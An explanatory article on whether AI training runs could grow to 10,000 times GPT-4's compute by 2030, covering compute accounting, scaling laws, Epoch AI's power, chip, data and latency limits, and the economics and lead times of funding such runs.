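# Could AI training grow 10,000-fold by 2030, and what would it do for model performance?

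## What training scale is and how a 10,000-fold increase is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer performs to produce an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers write these large totals in shorthand, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25, or 10,000 times as much, and could work through hard problems, while GPT-2 could produce rudimentary text.

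In August 2024 the research group Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That would be another increase of the same size, to 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The group based this on an analysis of the supply of electricity, chips and data, and of the communication delays inside very large computing clusters.

Epoch AI's claim that the training run is feasible concerns engineering and supply. It left open whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars involved. Epoch AI also wrote that advances as drastic as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4 might follow, which is quite uncertain. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to raise test scores, but higher scores may or may not go with more useful work. To assess that last step, some researchers use a model's time horizon, the length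 of task it completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The run could happen and produce disappointing gains, or better methods could deliver the gains without it.

### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

A language model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a huge body of data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right answers slightly more likely. The loss is the average error in these predictions. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because no model could predict text perfectly. The reducible loss is the amount by which a model's loss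 exceeds the lowest possible loss.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a software bug, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. This stage once took little compute but now takes much more. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, a figure that stood out to Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

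Training compute is the computation used in the final run that produces a model. It excludes earlier experiments and inference compute, which is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model.

For pretraining there is a simple way to work out the total, and it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. So each parameter costs 6 FLOP for every token of training data:

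C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15e23 FLOP. A table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 3.14e23.

The rule ignores computation that grows with the length of text the model considers at once, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. Some newer models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so for those models N must count only that fraction. The rule fits reinforcement learning even less well. The model must first generate its attempts, and other software may have to simulate an environment or grade the answers, so counting the tokens in the training data understates the computation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September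 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also discusses the difficulty of deciding what should count as training compute, and cites reports that the later stages of training could soon match pretraining in size.

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model or use more data. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues thought most additional compute should go into model size. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every evaluation.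 Its ratio is the source of the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

(The two teams did not even count parameters the same way. As *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that translate tokens and their positions into numbers, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them.)

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes C ≈ 120 × N². A compute-optimal model trained with GPT-4's compute budget would have about 410 billion parameters and use 8 trillion tokens. At 2e29 FLOP, it would have 41 trillion parameters and use about 820 trillion tokens. Under this rule, a 10,000-fold increase in compute makes both the model and its dataset 100 times larger.

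The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is not always 20. When Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model, it fitted its own curves to small training runs and extrapolated to 3.8e25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the result as 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need nearly 1,200 trillion tokens. All such recommendations rest on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that these laws are local empirical models, not a universal theorem.

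### Ten thousand times what?

The 10,000-fold figure depends on using GPT-4 as the starting point. GPT-4 was already a slightly old model by August 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used about 4e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated 5e25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model with an estimate at the time. An Epoch AI summary still online in September 2026 lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP.

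| Baseline | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 2e29 FLOP as a multiple | 1e29 FLOP as a multiple | Years to 2e29 at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4e25 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 6.1 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5e25 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 400 | 200 | 4.3 |

Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. In orders of magnitude, which is how scaling laws treat compute, that is about a third of the way from GPT-4 to 2e29 FLOP. Some of the benefit of a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 is therefore already in models that people can use, and the remaining increase from Grok 4 is 400-fold.

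The 1e29 column reflects the forecast in *AI in 2030* that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of "today's largest models". This multiple is a tenth of Epoch AI's earlier one mainly because the baseline changed from GPT-4 to the models of 2025. The endpoint fell only from 2e29 to about 1e29 FLOP. Five years of growth at 4x a year also gives roughly a thousandfold increase (1,024, to be exact). The shorter companion piece, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, keeps the old baseline and correctly puts the increase at thousands of times GPT-4's compute, since 1e29 is 5,000 times 2e25.

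Still, 1,000 is on the generous side. It implies a 2025 model trained with 1e26 FLOP, one-thousandth of the forecast 1e29. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes some near that level, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5e26. But the list also puts Grok 3, the largest run of 2025, at 4.6e26, and the forecast is about 200 times that.

### How long it takes, and where the growth comes from

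If growth is steady, the number of years a 10,000-fold increase takes is the logarithm of 10,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is 8.4 years at 3x a year, 6.6 years at 4x and 5.7 years at 5x. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training would reach that scale by the end of 2028 at 5x a year and by late 2029 at 4x, but at 3x it would miss 2030 and get there in the middle of 2031.

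Epoch AI's 2024 projection started from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8e25 FLOP, and multiplied by 4.1 for each of six years to reach about 2e29. The 4.1 was based on past growth, which Epoch AI had found to be 4x to 5x a year in several subsets of its database. It checked this range against recent models. Starting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives a largest model of 1e25 by March 2023, and growth of 5x gives 3e25. GPT-4, at 2e25, falls in between. That is a decent check, but the trend is less certain than a single rate suggests. For the ten largest models at any given time, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2x a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. That fit excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, whose compute went mostly into simulated games. Including them lowers the best fit for recent growth to 3.3x a year, at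 which a 10,000-fold increase takes 7.7 years.

A training run can grow by using more chips, using faster chips, or running for longer. Epoch AI found that from 2018 onwards, the number of chips in leading training runs grew 1.69x a year, the length of the runs 1.53x, and the speed of the chips 1.41x. Multiplied together, these make 3.6x a year, a little less than the 4.17x Epoch AI measured directly for training compute, because the records for many models are missing some figures.

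These growth rates multiply, so a fair comparison uses logarithms. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's director told the podcast host Daniel Filan that fourfold yearly growth in compute was about five times the improvement in chips, which get 35% better a year for the same money. When Filan asked whether it was twelve times, Sevilla explained that he was counting in orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth is 0.6 a year and 35% is a bit over 0.1, so better value for money explains about a fifth of the growth in compute. By the same method, Epoch AI's three components of growth contribute roughly 40% (more chips), a third (longer runs) and just over a quarter (faster chips).

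In those proportions, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 42 times as many chips, each about 12 times as fast, running for about 21 times as long. GPT-4's run reportedly lasted around 100 days, so a run 21 times as long would take more than five and a half years. No sensible company would train a model for that long because, as Sevilla pointed out to Filan, a developer that began years later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast therefore allows runs to become only about three times as long by 2030, and the rest of the increase has to come from chips. Epoch AI has since warned that if runs stop getting longer, overall growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster than before. If only the number and speed of chips grew, at their past rates, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year, and a 10,000-fold increase would take more than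 ten years.

### Effective compute

Training methods improve as well as hardware, so newer methods need less compute to reach the same performance. This reduction is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. It is roughly the compute that a developer using the base year's methods would have needed for the same result.

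Effective compute grows much faster than raw compute. By Sevilla's rough estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. If raw compute also grows 4x a year, effective compute grows 12x a year and reaches 10,000 times GPT-4 in 3.7 years instead of 6.6. Counting from March 2023, that would be around the end of 2026, when raw compute on the same trend would be up only about 170-fold. The date for reaching 10,000 times GPT-4 therefore differs by about three years depending on which measure is used. Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 refers to raw compute.

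The effective compute figure is also less certain than a FLOP count, which measures the operations a machine actually performed. Effective compute describes a hypothetical training run that uses old methods at a scale where nobody has run them, and efficiency gains measured on modest models may not hold for much larger ones.

### Estimating what developers do not disclose

Most of the figures above are estimates by outsiders. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to apply the factor of six. OpenAI never published enough about GPT-4, and the other leading companies have become more secretive too. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the methods for estimating the missing figures.

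When a developer gives the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch AI uses them to count operations. Otherwise, it tries to multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip, and the utilization, which is the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Utilization is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT would take a single Nvidia V100 chip about 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 1.25e14 operations a second, so with an assumed utilization of 30%, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP.

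For Grok 4, the inputs to the same calculation are rough. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. (Analysts use the H100 as a common unit, converting mixed collections of chips into the number of H100s with the same computing speed.) Epoch AI based this estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it describes xAI's public statements as "often vague". An H100 performs about 1e15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30% to 50% utilization those hours yield between 2.7e26 and 4.4e26 FLOP. The headline figure of 5e26 is a little above that range. Perhaps xAI ran its chips unusually well, or did some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as one FLOP each, so switching to 8-bit raises a run's FLOP count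 for the same amount of chip time.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using other models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. Epoch AI found that this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known compute. Some errors are larger, such as its estimate of 4.6e24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0e24. For Gemini Ultra, the estimates from scores and hardware were similar, which gave Sevilla some confidence in the 5e25 FLOP figure, though he told Filan it could still be off by a factor of five.

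Estimating training compute from test scores has two further drawbacks. These estimates cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores, and Epoch AI tells users of its data to exclude them from that kind of analysis. Epoch AI also does not use the method for reasoning models. These models use extra inference compute to work through a problem before they answer, so their scores no longer reflect training alone. Epoch AI's list gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

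Epoch AI attaches a 90% confidence band to each estimate in its database. The band is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, the baseline for the whole 10,000-fold claim, because that estimate relies on second-hand reporting. Taken literally, a factor of 31 means that 2e29 FLOP could be anywhere from about 300 to about 300,000 times GPT-4. (Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4 the milder label "low-precision", so the literal reading is probably too harsh.)

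These uncertainties shift the projected dates less than one would expect. If compute grows 4x a year, a threefold error in the baseline moves the arrival of a 10,000-fold increase by less than ten months, and a 31-fold error moves it by two and a half years. Secrecy about unreleased models has a similarly small effect. Sevilla estimated that the models companies are testing internally may be two to four times larger than any public model, a lead of six months to a year at that growth rate.

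## The case that a 10,000-fold increase is feasible by 2030

In an August 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data a single developer could obtain by 2030, and calculated the largest training run each would allow. It derived a fourth limit from the training steps that must happen one after another. The lowest of the four limits determines the largest feasible run. Epoch started from the existing plans of power companies and chipmakers, and gave each result as a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

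| Limit | Supply for one developer in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, many linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | Text, images and video | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
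| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. Latency, the unavoidable delay inside the computation, is a much looser limit. Estimates of the limit set by data span more than three orders of magnitude, so they hardly narrow down how far training could grow.

### Power

The power estimate starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. The servers and network around it nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, so Epoch AI allowed 1,700 watts per chip. The total for 16,000 chips is 27 megawatts (MW), about what 23,000 American households use on average.

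A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. With the same equipment and the same schedule it would need 135 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of the electricity the United States generates on average. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down. Chips were doing 28% more arithmetic per watt each year, which makes a factor of 4 by 2030. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would give a factor of 2. Runs would also last three times as long. Multiplied together these make 24, and 5,000 divided by 24 is about 200, so the run would need some 200 times the power of Llama's, or about 6 GW. (The longer run saves no energy. It draws the same amount more slowly, which is what matters to a power company with a limited connection to offer.)

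Run length is the least certain of the three factors. In a later white paper with EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because developers want to move on to the next model. If runs did not lengthen at all, the factor of 24 would drop to 8 and the run would need about 17 GW. But the leading AI chips had been gaining 40% a year in efficiency, according to the same paper, and that rate would bring the requirement down to about 9 GW. The paper's forecast for the largest run of 2030 is 4 to 16 GW, so the original 6 GW still looks possible but a little low.

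Epoch AI estimated from industry reports that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power. For comparison, large aluminum smelters, which are among the most power-intensive industrial sites, use around 1 GW. In 2024 Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, though two utilities were trying to limit it to 300 MW. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a campus that might need 5 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that a 5 GW site would be challenging to find. Even 5 GW would be only just enough for a training run of 2e29 FLOP, which would take over 300 days. A 100-day run would reach about 7e28 FLOP.

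Training across many linked sites avoids the need to find a single enormous power connection. Epoch AI estimated how much power such a network could draw by starting with the capacity of all American data centers, about 40 GW, and assuming it would grow 15% a year to about 90 GW in 2030. It subtracted 60 GW for websites, cloud storage and other uses unrelated to AI, which left 30 GW. Epoch estimated that the best-supplied developer could use 26% of that, or 8 GW, for one training run.

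AI gets the data center capacity left over after other uses, so a modest change in the growth rate of total capacity has a large effect. If capacity grows 10% a year, about 11 GW is left for AI, with about 3 GW of that for the training run. At 30% a year, which Epoch AI also considered achievable, about 133 GW is left for AI and 35 GW for the run. Uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for much of the width of the 2 to 45 GW range.

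Distant sites also have to keep their copies of the model identical. Each site processes its part of a batch of training data, works out how the parameters should change, and exchanges these changes, called gradients, with the other sites before the next batch begins. The distance between sites does little to limit training. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around a fiber loop of 11,000 km, which is long enough to join the main American data center hubs, and each exchange needs two trips around the loop. That leaves time for 240 million exchanges in 300 days, enough for a run of 6e31 FLOP.

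Link bandwidth is a more serious constraint. A model with 16 trillion parameters would need about five seconds for each exchange through a single 2024 network switch, which handles 51 terabits a second. That would limit a 300-day training run to 3e28 FLOP. But a company can install many switches side by side, and new switches get 40% to 60% faster each year. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Even the low end exceeds 2e29 FLOP, so power is a tighter limit than bandwidth.

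Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example in which 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States share a 10 GW training run over 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch takes nearly five seconds to process and the exchange between sites takes 0.22 seconds, so the network lengthens a 100-day run by five days at most. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The drawbacks are practical, such as extra points of failure and the need for permits in many states, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. With chips available in 2025, the 23 sites would produce 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, a quarter of the target, so reaching it would require better chips, a longer run or both.

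None of these estimates assumes an unusual effort to build power plants. Epoch AI calculated that a developer who paid for its own new gas plants would add about 40% to its spending on chips by 2030, which anyone who can buy the chips could afford. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and the average wait to connect a new power plant to the grid had recently reached five. A government could presumably remove some of these delays. In a study of a hypothetical national AI project, Epoch AI found that a 7.4 GW site in Texas or Pennsylvania would take only a small percentage of the state's generating capacity, and that chips would be scarcer than power for a while.

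### Chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, could have made many more of them in 2024. Two million H100s a year would have taken about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chip. But high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were scarce. An H100 needs stacks of this memory to deliver data fast enough to keep its processor busy, and advanced packaging is the delicate step in which TSMC joins the memory to the processor. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to increase it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and forecasts for their growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

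Epoch AI assumed that output of AI chips would grow between 30% and 100% a year. Over six years, the low rate multiplies output by about 5 and the high rate by 64. It also assumed that the chips would get 44% faster each year. From these rates, it estimated that one developer would have 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for a training run. The median, 100 million, would be enough for 9e29 FLOP. If TSMC used all its advanced production for AI chips, the limit would rise to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

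The target requires much less than the median. Epoch AI's sum is short:

16 million chips × 2e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.58e7 seconds ≈ 2e29 FLOP

The second number is the top speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the third is the utilization, and the last is six months in seconds. With 30% utilization, the run would need 21 million H100-equivalents, so "roughly 20 million" is a fair summary. With 16-bit arithmetic at the original 40% utilization, it would need 32 million. After six years of 44% annual improvement, one chip would do the work of about nine H100s, and fewer than 2 million physical chips would be enough.

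(The study contains two figures of 100 million that are easy to confuse. One is the median supply for a single run. The other is the supply the whole world would need for a run of 2e29 FLOP to be possible, if one developer could get only a fifth of it.)

### The share one developer can command

The chip estimate and the estimate for linked sites both depend on how much of the available hardware one company can put into one run. Epoch AI used 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%. It based this on Google, which had the largest stock of AI chips at the start of 2024, estimated at between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Epoch AI multiplied its best guess for Google's share, a third, by the 80% of its stock that it assumed a company could use for training.

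The argument for giving training 80% of compute rests on a trade-off with inference. If a developer uses more compute to train a model, the model can need less inference compute to produce work of the same quality. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives the example of a lab that uses 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by nine-tenths, the lab could get the same output by using 10 units on each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. So a developer should divide its compute fairly evenly between training a model and running it. But each new model takes more compute to train than the last. If training compute grows 4x a year, serving last year's model takes one unit for every four that go into training the new one, so training gets 80% of the total.

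So far, developers have used only a minority of their research compute for final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12% and 23%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Research is also only part of total compute use. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

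These are shares of a year's compute or spending, so a three-month run can occupy a lot of hardware and still be a small part of the year's total. A footnote in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a better comparison. It puts a frontier run at about 2.5% of the installed capacity of AI chips while the run is under way, about a tenth of the assumed 26%. The company shares also look a bit high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold, but Google DeepMind probably used less than half of Google's share.

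If the run's share is 2.5%, the median chip limit falls from 9e29 to about 9e28 FLOP, and the run gets less than 1 GW of the 30 GW of power for AI. Either limit would rule out a run of 2e29 FLOP.

However, the 2.5% share reflects what companies have chosen to do. A company that wanted the largest possible run could postpone experiments for some months or rent more compute. Epoch AI treats the low share as room to grow. If installed capacity grows 2.3x a year, as *AI in 2030* projects, and the largest run grows 4x a year, the run's share would climb from 2.5% to 26% in a little over four years, around the end of 2029. In 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled, and at that pace the share would take about eight years to reach 26%. So the assumption is defensible for 2030, but it requires developers to concentrate their hardware to a degree that none has yet shown.

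### Latency

A company with unlimited chips still could not train a model in an afternoon. A model consists of layers, each of which needs the output of the one before. Batches have to wait for one another too, because each needs the parameters as the last one left them. The shortest possible run is therefore

minimum time = time per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Adding chips cannot reduce the time per layer below a certain minimum. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) measured about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100. Sharing the result among the eight chips in a server adds about nine more. Each layer needs eight rounds of multiplication and sharing per batch, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so Epoch AI calculated a minimum of 110 microseconds per layer. The minimum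 is closer to 400 microseconds when chips in many servers have to coordinate.

Larger batches would mean fewer of them, but this helps only up to a point. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, and doubling it roughly halves the number of steps the model needs. Once the estimate is good, further examples mostly confirm it. The batch size at which the benefit starts to fade is the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines it by counting the steps a model needs to reach a fixed loss: past the critical size, that number falls much more slowly than the batch grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

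improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical size ÷ batch size)

A batch of the critical size achieves half of the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so it uses ten times the computation for less than twice the progress.

Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size that GPT-4 is rumored to have reached. At 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6e31 FLOP. Allowing for slower communication between servers and for batches that grow with the model, the limit ranges from 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. A compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP would be well below this limit. Its model would have about 420 layers and train on 14 million batches, so by the same formula its minimum training time would be about eight days at 120 microseconds per layer and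 less than four weeks at 400.

Long before latency makes a run impossible, chips begin to waste time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, a problem Epoch AI mentioned in a note but did not model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, for a three-month run with the usual networking of 2024, utilization starts to fall at about 1e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the target. Faster connections between servers would raise that threshold to about 1e30 FLOP. The 40% utilization in the chip calculation therefore depends on better networks than most clusters had, or on larger batches.

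Larger batches seem likely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's threshold rises with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, and their baseline was 4 million tokens and 100 layers. With 60 million tokens and 420 layers, the threshold would be about 13 times as high, and training for six months instead of three would raise it another fourfold. Together, these changes would put it above 2e29 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek has already trained a model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and Epoch AI extrapolated from this to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens. Nobody has tested that figure near full scale, but the run could be possible even if the figure is wrong.

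### How the limits combine

Epoch AI combined these estimates in a simulation. For each uncertain quantity, such as the growth of chip production, the group chose a low, a middle and a high value, and the simulation drew at random from a probability distribution fitted to them. To set the power limit, the simulation calculated the largest training run that a network of sites could support, given both its power and its bandwidth, and the largest that a single campus could support, then used the larger of the two.

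The simulation's draws are correlated. Fast growth in chip production tends to come with fast growth in data center power, because the simulation assumes that investors who pay for one will pay for the other. Slow progress in chip efficiency tends to come with longer training runs, since a developer then gains less by waiting for better hardware. This second correlation makes the bad cases less severe, because longer runs partly make up for less efficient chips. It also makes run length an important assumption. Runs in the simulation last from about two to nine months, and the longest gets 4.5 times as much training compute from the same chips and power as the shortest. Only the developer's share and the growth rates of chip production and data center power have a comparable effect on the result.

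Epoch AI wrote that a 2e29 FLOP training run would be "very likely possible" by 2030, but its own ranges suggest a weaker claim. The power range for linked sites runs from 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, with 2e29 in the middle on a logarithmic scale. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical, there is about an even chance of having enough power for the run, and the chip and data ranges also begin below 2e29. However, the power estimate assumes that nobody builds more than utilities and analysts were forecasting in 2024. A developer prepared to pay for its own plants several years ahead could escape much of that limit, and would then face the chip limit, whose median is more than four times the target. The 2e29 figure is therefore best read as a central estimate of what the industry could do without extraordinary measures.

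### Who would pay for it

Leaving out willingness to pay is a large omission, because the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or about half that if the run took six months. The study did give some reasons companies might spend the money. Spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5x a year, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a $100 billion data center project. The main reason was the potential revenue. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that captured a third of one percent of that would bring in $200 billion annually. An appendix also calculates that if full automation made people almost infinitely rich, bringing it forward from 30 years away to 20 would be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year. Epoch AI itself calls the assumptions behind that calculation aggressive, and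 it seems unlikely to persuade companies to spend the money.

A year later, *AI in 2030* made a more practical case, based on revenue. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and its parent company would be one of the main buyers of such hardware, although Epoch AI states that the conclusions are the authors' own. Sales at the largest AI developers had been growing two- to threefold a year. At threefold, they would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, about as much as the largest cluster would cost. Investors could wait for income from one cluster before funding a larger one. The same chips can also train several models and then serve customers, so each model's share of the cost is in the billions.

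The revenue can keep growing only if AI is worth that much to its users. Epoch AI estimated that doubling output on half of the tasks that people can do remotely would add 7% to 10% to GDP, while the projected revenues required a gain of only about 1%. It also estimated that Nvidia would need annual revenue of about $200 billion to justify its share price at the time, and that Nvidia's customers would have to earn more than that from AI services. Share prices can be wrong, so this is better evidence of what investors expect than of AI's value, but investors fund construction based on what they expect.

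Revenue has since grown faster than the report assumed. Epoch AI recorded Anthropic's annualized revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and to nearly $45 billion by May. If growth slowed to a tripling each year from there, revenue would still pass $200 billion in the autumn of 2027. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Developers have to pay for inference and staff out of their revenue before they can pay for a larger training run. Even so, the assumption that looked most speculative in 2024, that someone would fund the growth, has held up well so far.

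The leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Total spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders' share stops rising, growth of 4x a year would require that spending to more than double every year. It considers this possible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

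## The case that growth will slow before 2030

### Larger projects take longer to build

Developers need time to turn money into computing power, and the more they spend, the longer it takes. In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this, together with investors' caution, would probably slow the growth of compute soon. Nobody knows what a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next one than to fund the whole increase at once. Each round of investment also has a longer lead time (the time from planning a project to deploying its model), so investors have to wait longer each time to learn whether it paid off.

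Investors do seem to be cautious about very large sums. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. The lead times, as Epoch AI estimated them, run from almost nothing to five years:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
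| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Google Cloud customers can reserve chips a few days ahead or less, but Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion campus, which will draw more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years. TSMC expected to spend about three years building its plant in Arizona, and permits can add years before construction starts, so a new chip factory can take even longer.

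From these figures, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2x a year. On this trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

That five-year delay looks too long for the rule that produces it. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets a later date by letting the delays accumulate. But even if the first step took a year longer than on trend and the second took two years longer, the cluster would still arrive in about 2033. Elsewhere in the same article, the increase in lead time is eight months per step instead of a year, and possibly only four.

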